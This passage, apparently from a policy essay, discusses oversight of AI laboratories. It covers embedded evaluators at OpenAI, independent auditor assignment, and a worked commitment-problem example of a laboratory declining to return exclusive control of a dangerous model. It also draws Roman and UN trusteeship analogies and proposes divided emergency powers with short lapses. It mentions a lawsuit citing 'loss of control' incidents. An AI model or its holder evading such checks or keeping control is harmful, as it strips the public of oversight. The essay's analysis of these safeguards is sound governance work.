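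If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

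Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses, however, that Apollo may publicly explain what limited its work, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four evaluators a good choice. He concludes that the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's promise. He is right about the promise, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without permission.

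These evaluators can't permit or forbid anything, and none of OpenAI's four evaluators covers how it decides who gets Daybreak. Courts have more power, since a judge can order a company to produce documents that it would not show to an evaluator. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

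Changing who hires the evaluators would also help. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned some factories a random auditor, who was paid from a common fund and knew the readings might be rechecked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, but assigning evaluators this way would at least stop a laboratory from choosing the one it expects to be most lenient.

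### Why a holder may not give control back

Even a well-supervised restriction should end when the danger has passed. The trouble is that the holder may have become much stronger by then.

Suppose a government lets one laboratory hold a dangerous model for a year while everyone else repairs their computers, and the laboratory promises to hand control to a public body afterwards. Handing over control would be worth 20 to the laboratory in fees and reputation. Keeping control would be worth 100, but it would lose 50 if it tried to keep control and the government forced it out. When the laboratory makes the promise, the government has a 90 per cent chance of forcing it out, so trying to keep control would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35.

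| When | Government's chance of forcing a handover | Value of refusing | Value of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | −35 | 20 |
| A year later | 30% | 55 | 20 |

The laboratory's promise to give up exclusive control after a year looks safe at first because the laboratory would not yet benefit from breaking it. But during the year it uses the model to improve its research, and ministries come to depend on the laboratory, so the government can no longer easily force it to give up control. Economists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even if the laboratory made the promise sincerely. A government that foresees this may refuse to allow the restriction, even if a year's exclusive control would have made everyone safer.

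On these numbers, the laboratory will keep its promise as long as the government's chance of forcing a handover stays above about 53 per cent. The government could keep it above that level by using several suppliers, holding part of the decryption key and setting up the public body before the year begins. It could also pay the laboratory to leave, but the price would rise with the laboratory's strength.

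Even a well-intentioned actor may keep the power to restrict dangerous uses for too long, because it may sincerely believe that the danger continues. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest that if uncontrolled competition threatened humanity's survival, it might be better to let some actor gain a decisive lead, which it could use to stabilize the world by centralizing control of the dangerous technology. Such an actor could probably not be forced to give up its lead, so anyone who accepts this option would need to create the means of returning control before the lead became decisive.

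### Roman dictators and UN trust territories

A time limit on a power helps because the power ends if the legislature does nothing, rather than continuing until the legislature repeals it. But legislatures often renew such powers. In 2001 the US Congress gave investigators wider powers to demand business records in terrorism cases, set to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them repeatedly, and they didn't lapse until 2020.

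The Roman republic limited the term of its most powerful office. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator for a particular task, for at most six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated the army that had trapped a Roman force, and resigned after about two weeks. Parts of the story may be legend, but Rome had dozens of dictators over the following centuries, and almost all gave up the office on time.

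Early Roman dictators such as Cincinnatus had little choice but to give up power, because someone else had appointed them, the other magistrates stayed in office, and their soldiers were citizens who went home after the campaign. The system failed once armies became personally loyal to their generals. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, after his troops had taken Rome. He later resigned, but nobody could have forced him to. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and his opponents killed him within weeks. A laboratory that works mainly through AI agents would resemble Caesar more than Cincinnatus, because its workforce would not go home when the emergency ended.

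After the Second World War, the United Nations placed eleven territories under the temporary administration of states that were supposed to prepare them for self-government or independence. Inhabitants could petition the UN, which also sent missions to the territories.

Of the UN trust territories, only Somaliland, under Italy, had an end date from the start. In 1950 the UN gave Italy ten years to run it and sent a council of three other countries to advise Italy in the territory. Somaliland became independent in July 1960, a few months early. Italy had lost the war and could not have stayed against the UN's wishes.

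The Pacific islands under the United States took much longer, and the last of them, Palau, became independent only in 1994, after 47 years. One cause was that the Security Council supervised the islands, and the United States had a veto there. Another was that Palau's voters repeatedly fell short of the 75 per cent majority needed to approve an agreement with the United States.

South Africa refused to place South West Africa (now Namibia), which it had governed since the First World War, under the new system. The General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate in 1966 and the International Court of Justice declared its presence there illegal in 1971, but the territory did not become independent until 1990. A fixed date and an outside judge were therefore not enough when the holder of power was stronger than anyone willing to remove it.

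A law on cyber-capable models could make a developer's authority to choose users expire after a year, with a licensing body already staffed to take over. Anthropic expects the organizations it approves to replace their access keys at least every seven days, but it faces no comparable deadline on its own power to decide who qualifies.

Access to Mythos models has nevertheless widened quickly without such a law. In April only about 50 organizations had access, and by October verified individuals on paid plans could apply for it. Competition probably helped, since Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within a year. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw this access.

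### Whether divided control is too slow

The most practical objection to dividing control is that it can be too slow during an attack. If criminals steal a model on a Saturday night, someone must act before three organizations can meet. Defenders may also need help immediately, as Hugging Face did when the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests.

One party should be able to act first, and the others should have to review the action soon afterwards. Any of the three could suspend a user or issue an emergency permit, but either measure would lapse after 72 hours unless a second party agreed. Similarly, under American foreign-intelligence law, the attorney general can authorize emergency surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. Such a deadline protects people only if the reviewers are willing to refuse, and that court has approved most applications.

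Suspensions need a deadline too. The American government's June order kept Mythos 5 from everyone for two weeks, including the organizations using it to repair their software. A 72-hour limit would have forced officials to justify the order to a second body while the damage was still small.

This reply works less well for a crisis that lasts for years, such as a race with a hostile state. Leaders could plausibly justify renewing their emergency powers every time, and the other parties might be too frightened to refuse. A single holder might also act faster and more consistently in such a race. If a society accepts a single holder despite the risk, the other parties should keep their own parts of the key, their own experts and enough compute to run the model without the holder's help.
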